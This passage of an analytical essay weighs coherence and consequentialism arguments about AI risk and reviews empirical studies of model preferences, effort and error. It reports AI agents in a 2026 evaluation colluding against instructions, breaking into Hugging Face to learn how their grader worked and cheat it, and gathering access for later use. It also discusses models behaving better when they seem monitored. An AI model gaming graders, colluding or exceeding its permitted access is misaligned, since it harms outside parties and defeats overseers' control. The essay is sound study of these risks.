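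Ngo wasn't sure that "consequentialism" was a clear enough idea to predict anything. He asked for an impressive advance prediction based on it, to help tell whether it was a precise concept or a suggestive metaphor. Yudkowsky answered that this test suits a theory like Newton's gravity but not a mathematical tool like calculus, which we judge by whether it fits the planets. He thought consequentialism was more like calculus, so we should ask how we know that real systems end up close to the abstraction. Ngo replied that he first needed to know whether the abstraction made sense. The 50-stage example supports Yudkowsky to some extent, because it gives us a rough, checkable prediction that systems that do well on long tasks should also find new routes when we block the usual one.

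By 2021 Shah accepted much of this argument. He already thought that deep reinforcement learning made goal-directed AI more likely, and he now agreed that high-impact plans require consequentialist reasoning and that people will build systems that produce them. But he thought such reasoning was dangerous only if it served a bad goal, and that there was a fair chance it would serve a good enough one without much special effort. He said he planned to aim the consequentialism at good ends rather than remove it. He also expected AI systems to improve smoothly as their rules of thumb gradually became less shallow, while he thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change.

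Shah's example of a better aim was to build an agent that is uncertain what people want and treats their behaviour as evidence. Such an agent can maximise expected utility while asking useful questions and avoiding irreversible actions. Yudkowsky objected that the agent will stop listening once it has learned enough, and that nobody knows how to ensure that it ends up learning what people really want. Both assumed the agent would be coherent, so we can't tell from its coherence which of them was right.

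### Planning a route without seeking power

Shah used Google Maps to show that an AI can be good at planning without pursuing the usual instrumental goals. The app compares many possible routes to the airport and picks a fast one, but it doesn't try to get more computers or stop you from closing it. Such an AI can find plans that achieve what a person wants when the person carries them out.

The reviewer who defended Yudkowsky's original meaning thought the Google Maps example was irrelevant because Google Maps searches inside a model of the world that somebody gave it. A generally intelligent system has to build its own model, and the reviewer thought any sufficiently sophisticated model would imply that survival and resources are useful. The reviewer also thought it makes little difference who carries out the plan, since a person who doesn't understand it is just an extension of the AI,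 and one who does might as well let the AI carry it out.

Yudkowsky had given a similar answer when Ngo suggested building an AI that only states plans, or one whose main aim is to produce plans with certain properties, such as deferring to a human user. Yudkowsky thought a powerful plan could be dangerous whoever carried it out. He accepted that other kinds of mind are possible, but thought they were hard to build because such restrictions tend to weaken the reasoning that makes the AI useful.

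However, an AI can know that resources are useful without trying to get them, just as a historian can know how a general seized power without wanting to do the same. Whether it tries to get them depends on which plans it considers and how it ranks them. If it considers every possible plan and ranks them only by the chance that a parcel arrives, the best plan may well include taking control of the roads, even if a person has to do the driving. If it considers only legal routes on existing roads, as Google Maps does, it can't choose that plan. Google Maps is therefore safe for the same reason as the chess program that considers only legal moves. The reviewer is right that these examples don't tell us how a more general planner would behave, but they do show that planning alone isn't enough to make a system seek power.

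Many of the tasks people give AI systems also have limits. Suppose you ask an assistant to book a table for four on Friday for less than £200. The result is easy to check, and after Friday the assistant has nothing left to pursue. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that safe AIs need not have goals about long-term outcomes. An assistant that completes a million such tasks might want each result only while it is working on it.

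Training an assistant to succeed at a million tasks could produce one that wants to follow instructions, one that wants high grades, or one that wants something unrelated and has noticed that good work keeps it in use. All three could have the same record of success. Soares made a similar point in the 2021 discussion about why a weak AI might accept correction. It might really be willing to be corrected, it might be pursuing what it considers good, or it might be pursuing something else and have calculated that accepting the correction is safer than risking a shutdown. A grade for success doesn't distinguish between these motives unless they lead to different behaviour during training.

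### Grading how a task was done

Trainers can also grade what a system does along the way, as MONA does through its overseer's approval. Mitchell Barrington proposed a strict version in *Absolutist AI* (2023), where absolute constraints forbid an AI certain acts however much value they would produce. Barrington argued that such an AI wouldn't maximise expected value or come under pressure from its environment to start doing so. This fits the earlier point that an absolute ban needn't expose an agent to a money pump.

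Suppose the courier robot can deliver 90% of its parcels without trouble. Another 9% are behind locked doors that it would have to force, and it can't deliver the last 1% at all. Its trainers give it 10 points for a delivery and take off 20 for forcing a door. A robot that never forces doors scores 9 on average. One that always does scores

$$0.99\times 10 - 0.09\times 20 = 8.1,$$

so training favours leaving the doors alone.

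Now suppose the trainers notice only a quarter of the forced doors. The robot that always forces them scores 9.45 and beats the honest one. Raising the penalty to 100 points would lower its score to 7.65. But a robot that forces only the doors the trainers won't notice delivers 96.75% of its parcels and scores about 9.7 whatever the penalty is. An absolute ban would have the same weakness if trainers tried to teach it through grades alone.

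In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes calls a general version of this problem the training argument. According to this argument, training selects the models with the highest reward, and in the limit those are the models that explicitly pursue only high reward. Byrnes thinks this points to something "real and scary", but only because developers usually reward systems for what they visibly do and achieve. He thinks people learn compassion and respect for norms from a different kind of reward, which depends partly on what they are thinking. If so, an AI might learn them similarly, but he says the science of such rewards is underdeveloped.

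Another commenter gave a different reason for doubt. A utility function that included the process preferences Byrnes wanted would turn out to be quite complicated if he tried to write it down, the commenter argued, so training was unlikely to produce it. Byrnes agreed that he hadn't written one down.

This objection seems weaker for language models, because human writing teaches them many complicated things that nobody has written down as a function. Byrnes himself thinks most of their competence comes from imitating people. In his partly made-up example, a model has to find a difficult mathematical proof. Its chance of success might be 10<sup>−50</sup> before any training, 0.1% after learning to predict human text, 1% after learning from human or AI feedback, and 30% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. On a logarithmic scale, about 95% of that improvement comes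 from learning to predict human text. A model that learns mainly by imitating people may also pick up human habits, including an ordinary reluctance to lie or break in.

Byrnes expects this protection to weaken as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, which selects for success by any means necessary. He suggests thinking of an exchange rate between added competence and added ruthlessness. Better graders and fewer loopholes would mean less added ruthlessness for the same gain in competence, but he doesn't know whether anyone can reduce it to zero.

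In February 2026 Byrnes published an essay on why he expects future AI to be ruthless. In the discussion below it, he developed the argument with a thought experiment in which millions of AIs are sealed in a box for thousands of years and invent whole new sciences. The AIs would need some way to select which new ideas to keep. Byrnes thinks this selection would have to depend on results, since otherwise errors would build up. Over the centuries, what the AIs had learned from people would then make up a shrinking share of what they knew.

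Byrnes's readers pointed out that people have also invented new sciences, and that social instincts kept most of them from becoming ruthless. One reader thought it more than 50% likely that training an AI to have a good character, and continuing that training, would be enough to preserve it. The reader also noted that people often pursue a smaller goal because it fits their values, and notice when it no longer does. Byrnes asked where the AIs would get the data to keep correcting themselves. I don't think his argument shows that their character must disappear. An AI can learn which theory of metals is true by testing ideas against results, and use that theory in a considerate way. The danger arises if the same process also determines which motives the AI keeps.

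Even if some developers train for good conduct, their AIs may lose out to others that care only about results. Byrnes calls this the external competition argument and doesn't think it is strong. He expects one AI to gain enough power to stop any rival from appearing, and thinks it could do this without being a pure consequentialist. John von Neumann wasn't one, he says, but an AI equivalent to a million very fast copies of him could do it. This reply isn't very comforting, and it depends on one AI winning early. If many AIs compete for a long time, the ones with fewer scruples may have an advantage, unless people or other AIs refuse to deal with them.

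One of Shah's commenters suggested that we might trade away the distant future, because people tend to act as if they cared little about it. An agent with a longer horizon could offer us whatever we want until the year 2200 in exchange for everything after that.

### What the Hugging Face agents wanted

Yudkowsky's comment cited an incident from July 2026 as evidence. AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Yudkowsky thought they succeeded because training had given them preferences that worked together. In his view, agents with arbitrary preferences about each small decision would have been too incoherent to get out of their test environment.

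The most detailed account of the agents' motives is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research studied about 1,300 records of what the agents did and wrote while reasoning. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack.

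An AI system sorted the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several. It found that 97 wanted to learn about or gain access to the program that would grade them, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 wanted infrastructure or access that the group could share, and only 21 wanted to help or strengthen the other agents. METR didn't have time to check these classifications in detail, but they fit its wider conclusion that the agents mainly wanted to understand the grading so that they could cheat.

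Many of the agents couldn't have succeeded without cheating. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks in this test had never been solved by any of its models, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from those 198. Most of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but they believed the grader would also check how they had found it. The grader didn't check this, so attacking another company didn't improve their scores.

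On one reading, the agents were seeking an outcome within their task and ignored the limits on how to reach it. ndurner's *The OpenAI "rogue AI" that wasn't* repeats a description of them as "means-misaligned" but not "ends-misaligned", since they wanted only to complete the task. *How on earth did OpenAI train a model that is more loyal*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also describes them as narrowly fixed on satisfying their grader. This reading fits most of the reasons METR found.

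But the agents took broad actions even though their goal was narrow. Similarly, the courier robot whose only goal is to deliver a parcel by Friday may still force a door to do it. ndurner also repeats a researcher's view that reward hacking doesn't imply instrumental convergence. That is true in general, but some of these agents did collect access because it might be useful later, which is a small and short-lived version of what Omohundro predicted.

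The agents showed much less interest in their own survival. Some ran experiments that were likely to end their own attempt at the task, to give the others information about the grader. One agent still had most of its budget left when the others persuaded it to do this. These agents seem to have wanted something beyond their own tasks, such as success for the whole group.

A less dramatic explanation is that many of these agents believed the grader would fail them anyway, so they thought they had little to lose. That agent, for example, reasoned that its own utility might already be close to zero. OpenAI also thinks the unauthorised communication began because the agents generalised from training in which they were supposed to work together. Helping whoever asks may be a habit from that training, which would make it closer to a process preference than to a goal about the world. But OpenAI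 reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks altogether and looked for whatever might be useful to the "collective", so a habit of cooperating can lead an agent to adopt somebody else's goal.

The agents also had some preferences about how to act. A few saw what the others were doing, called it unethical and refused to take part. One agent suggested emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and another vetoed this as manipulative, although the group was already using a system it had broken into. METR found that such concerns rarely changed what the agents did, and that more than 90% of those active in the group at the time joined the attack. One agent reasoned that the attack was outside its intended scope, but that its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. So training for success had left the agents with some scruples, but in most of them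 these were too weak to change what they did.

The models' behaviour also depended heavily on the circumstances. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure during this kind of evaluation. Adding the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses could make such attacks more than 100 times rarer. That would be surprising if the model had a fixed goal of succeeding by any means, though a model might also behave better because its context suggests that it is being monitored.

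The training history supports at least part of Yudkowsky's argument. OpenAI found that complex forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training then reinforced them. OpenAI now makes wider use of graders that judge how a system did a task as well as whether it finished, and that reward stopping safely when a task is impossible. These graders change what counts as success, so they may change the preferences the system learns. The locked-door problem will remain if the graders miss too much.

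We can't tell from the break-in whether the agents' goals would have outlasted their tasks. To find out, we would want to watch an agent that had passed its test and still had the access it had gained. But submitting an answer ended an agent's run, and many of the agents at the centre of the attack stopped suddenly on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't determine.

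## What tests of current AI systems show

Training may give an AI system goals, but the coherence argument specifically predicts that a model will do more to bring about the outcomes it prefers as its preferences become more consistent. Tests on language models would support this prediction if more coherent models put more effort into reaching outcomes they prefer without being told to pursue them. Tests would count against it if models ranked outcomes more and more consistently but the rankings made no difference to what they did. Effort toward a goal that a user has assigned is little evidence either way.

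### What models choose and how they play

The newest test compares models' answers to simple choice questions with how they play games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) gave three mid-sized models 15 sets of choices, such as how to divide money between themselves and someone else. The models then played three games with a partner whose strategy the prompt described.

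In one game, players decide how many tokens to contribute to a common fund. Suppose each token you contribute gives you back 0.4 tokens and gives your partner 0.8. Contributing a token leaves you 0.6 tokens worse off and your partner 0.8 better off, so you will contribute if you value both players' tokens equally, but not if you value only your own.

Abels and colleagues used each model's choices to estimate how much weight it gave to its own earnings, its partner's earnings, equality and a stated effect on the environment. Their method allowed for short-sighted planning, habit and random mistakes. In the choice questions, all three models gave a partner's earnings about as much weight as their own. In the games, they gave a partner's earnings almost no weight, and they gave the environment less weight than in the choice questions.

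The models' choices weren't random, since estimates from one game helped predict choices in the others. Perhaps a prompt about a game makes a model play to win, regardless of what it would do with a simple gift of money. Either way, we couldn't have used the models' answers to the questions to predict what they would pursue in the games.

Abels and colleagues explicitly told the models to care only about the environment, but how closely the models followed this instruction depended on the game. The estimated weight they placed on the environment averaged 0.99 out of 1 in a game about preventing a shared loss, but 0.42 in a game about using up a shared resource.

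### How coherent are the preferences?

The best-known evidence that models' preferences become more coherent comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers showed 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked them to choose one outcome from each pair by answering only "A" or "B". They asked each question several times, with the outcomes in both orders, then calculated how often a model chose each outcome.

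They fitted these choices with a utility function that allows for some inconsistency by giving each outcome an average utility and a variance. The predicted probability that the AI chooses x over y is Φ(d/s), where d is the average utility of x minus that of y, and s is the square root of the sum of their variances. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the averages are 1.5 for x and 0.5 for y, and both variances are 0.5, the AI should choose x about 84% of the time.

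This function predicted new choices better for models that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Those models also produced fewer cycles like the fruit trader's. A model choosing at random between the outcomes in each pair would produce a cycle in 25% of groups of three outcomes, but the largest models did so in less than 1%. The value that more capable models gave a gamble was closer to the average value of its possible results, as expected utility theory requires.

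More capable models had less consistent preferences about time. GPT-4o discounted delayed money along a hyperbola, much like the agent that planned to wait for 12 points and then took 10. Across the models that gave usable answers, a hyperbola fitted better as capability rose, while an exponential curve fitted worse. So models can become more coherent at a single moment without becoming more consistent over time.

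A deeper problem with using these results to support the argument about AI risk is that Mazeika and colleagues asked the model which "implied state of the world" it would prefer. This wording restricts preferences to world states, which is the assumption the coherence argument was missing. A model can also answer these questions consistently without using its answers to decide what to do. The format forces an answer even when the model has no preference, although the researchers did check whether its choices were stable when they changed the order of the options.

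Two tests came closer to measuring goal-seeking. One measured whether models value things as means to an end. Suppose a good result is worth 1 and the alternative 0. A situation that leads to the good result 70% of the time should then be worth 0.7, and one that leads to it 20% of the time should be worth 0.2. In 20 small scenarios, larger models' utilities fitted this pattern better than smaller models' did, and the effect disappeared when the probabilities were unrealistic. This shows that the models can value a situation for what it is likely to lead to, which a good adviser can do without pursuing the result.

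The other test used open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. This is evidence that their preferences carry over to a different kind of question, but the models still only had to say what they would do.

Larger models gave answers that were more opposed to gaining power by coercion, but their stated preference for other kinds of power didn't change with scale. Their answers were also less accepting of large changes to their values, as Omohundro would expect, although Mazeika and colleagues didn't find that the models actively resisted such changes.

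The wording of a question also affects the preferences models express. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that most models preferred equal splits when dividing money, but hiding the social context moved them toward maximising their own payoff. *Utility Engineering* averages over some changes in presentation, so it may hide this kind of instability. *Mind the Gap* (2026) examines how the method of asking affects the difference between stated and revealed preferences.

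### Making models do what they choose

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made the choices less hypothetical by requiring 20 models to choose between pairs of tasks or questions and then start work on the one they chose. For questions like those people post on Quora, more capable models had fewer cyclic preferences, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the probability of a cycle.

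Part of this trend comes from models that often pick whichever option appears in a particular position. Without the most biased models, the correlation for the Quora questions was −0.60, and a second, rank-based test no longer found a clear trend. For work tasks, the correlation weakened to −0.25, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues prefer to include the biased models because those models' choices are incoherent whatever the cause. That makes sense for measuring coherence, but losing a habit of choosing option A is very different from acquiring a goal. Wang and colleagues also cite *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) as finding only moderate coherence in models' revealed preferences.

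These models' preferences look mostly like preferences about process, meaning what they spend their time doing. They avoided long, tedious tasks, liked explaining concepts, and disliked questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. Most of all, they liked questions that led them to write what they write when left alone, which is usually something contemplative. Preferences like these can be coherent without being about outcomes. Someone might always rather do a crossword than sort receipts, for example, without wanting the world to be any different afterwards.

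Wang and colleagues also gave the models free time with a web browser and a computer. More capable models used more tools, with a correlation of 0.65. This result comes closest to the predicted link, since the more capable models were also more coherent. But some of them drew fractals and one read astronomy news, while weaker models often got confused by the tools and gave up. Greater ability could explain both the coherence and the tool use without one causing the other.

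### Do models work harder for outcomes they prefer?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this more directly. They fitted utility functions to the choices of seven models, and the functions correctly predicted 94.4% of new choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition, and told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged pairs of entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

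If models worked harder for outcomes they preferred, the judges should have favoured the entries with a high-ranked outcome. They favoured them 51.2% of the time, which is about what we would expect from chance. The same judges noticed other changes to the prompt:

| Comparison | How often the judges preferred the first entry |
|---|---|
| Model urged to do well, or not urged | 76.8% |
| Model told it is "world-class", or "skilled" | 61.2% |
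| High-ranked outcome at stake, or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Harmful outcome at stake, or no outcome mentioned | 40.5% |

The top row shows that the models could have done better work, so they weren't already trying their hardest for every outcome. Offering to save 1,000 lives didn't produce better entries than offering nothing. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference either.

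This is good evidence against the link, because the preferences were coherent but had no detectable effect on effort. The bottom row is an exception, since the models did worse work when success would fund something harmful. They may have done so because they preferred to avoid that outcome. But Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so the cause could also be a learned reluctance to help with anything that sounds harmful. They didn't test the latest frontier models.

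Models' preferences have more influence on the advice they give. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five frontier models to rank 72 possible recipients of donations. A simulated user later asked the models where to donate, without anyone telling them to act on their preferences. Their recommendations closely matched their rankings, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98, and they refused more often to give advice about recipients they liked less.

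The effect on other work was small and inconsistent. Slama and colleagues told the models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one did slightly worse and two showed no clear effect. Even in the model with the strongest correlation, accuracy rose only from 88.9% to 89.5%. On longer tasks that required tools, no model showed a significant effect, although the test was too small to detect a weak one.

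So a user could end up giving money to a cause because a model prefers it. But when a model recommends a cause it prefers, it is doing almost the same thing as stating that preference. It would be stronger evidence of outcome-seeking if the model worked harder on an unrelated task to help that cause. Slama and colleagues limited the models' reasoning as far as they could and didn't test whether the models would make secret plans or resist being overruled.

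Testing whether models value survival would be more revealing, since survival is useful for almost any long-term goal. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) asked models to choose 1, 2 or 3 for that many points, and told them that choosing 3 would also bring a period of shutdown. A model that weighs points against shutdown should choose 3 when the shutdown is short and switch to another number once it is long enough. According to Slama and colleagues, most models in that study lacked a unified set of preferences. Even a clear switching point would only show how a model answers in a game where the prompt tells it to maximise points.

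### Effort toward an assigned goal

We can much more easily measure how hard a model tries to do what somebody asked. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, which Rohin Shah co-wrote, tests a model on the parts of a task separately, then checks whether it uses the same abilities in the whole task.

For example, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but each measurement is slightly wrong. The researchers first ask the model to only estimate one block's height, and record its errors. They then simulate how tall its towers would be if it estimated every block that well. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the simulated ones 17 cm and the model's real ones 16 cm. The model has used half of its ability, so it scores 0.5.

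Most of the eight models tested in early 2025 fell short of full effort on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger job. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full ability. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but the model still fell short of its full ability. The models came in roughly the same order across tasks, so the score seems to measure something fairly general about them.

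A model can have an ability without putting full effort into using it. GPT-4o built a tower almost perfectly when given a plan, but when it also had to make the plan, it did no better than models that were worse at building. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also warns that a model may fail because it lacks ability, not because it lacks interest in the goal. The agent it tested handled tasks with intermediate goals well, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behaviour.

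### Random errors and wrong goals

If capable AI systems pursue goals coherently, we might expect their failures to be coherent too. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how much of a model's error is systematic and how much is random. When a model does the same task many times, they split its average error into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

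Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. "Error-incoherence" is the variance divided by the total error.

Suppose a courier robot's task is to leave parcels at a door. If it always leaves them two metres to the right, its squared bias is 4, its variance is 0 and its error-incoherence is 0. If it leaves half of them two metres to the left and half two metres to the right, their average position is at the door, so its squared bias is 0, its variance is 4 and its error-incoherence is 1.

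Incoherence in this sense is different from violating the axioms. The second robot might want every parcel to be exactly two metres from the door and not care on which side. It would then be perfectly coherent but have the wrong goal, and it would still get the highest possible incoherence score. The fruit trader could make the same three losing trades every time and score 0.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that was random. Harder questions take longer, but this doesn't fully explain the result, because even on the same question, a larger share of the error was random in longer attempts than in shorter ones, with about the same accuracy.

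The random share of error (the part due to variance rather than bias) was smaller for larger Qwen3 models on easy questions. On the hardest questions, it tended to rise with model size, though that trend was noisy. The random share can rise even when a model is getting more reliable. If squared bias falls from 9 to 1 and variance falls from 1 to 0.5, both kinds of error shrink, but the random share rises from 10% to 33%.

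The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning they learned where to go faster than they learned to get there reliably. Averaging several attempts reduced the variance, but an agent acting in the world often can't undo a step and try again.

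Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their results are evidence against the idea that greater capability automatically makes behaviour more consistent over long stretches. But most of their tasks had a known right answer, and they didn't think training had rewarded the wrong thing. When training does reward the wrong thing, they expect systematic errors to dominate. The agents that attacked Hugging Face while trying to understand their grader may be an example of this.

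### Separating coherence from ability

More capable models differ from weaker ones in many ways, so comparing them can't show that coherence itself makes a model seek outcomes. A better experiment would train some copies of a model to rank outcomes more consistently, without changing which outcomes they favour on average. This may be feasible, since Mazeika and colleagues have trained a model's preferences to match those of a simulated citizen assembly.

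Each copy would then do routine office work. With a little extra effort, it could also bring about an outcome it had ranked highly but had not been asked to pursue. The researchers would sometimes block the easiest way to do this. If the original copies found another way in 5% of runs and the more coherent ones in 30%, with no difference in ability, that would be strong evidence that greater coherence makes models seek outcomes. If both did so in 5% of runs, the extra coherence would have changed the models' answers without making them seek outcomes.
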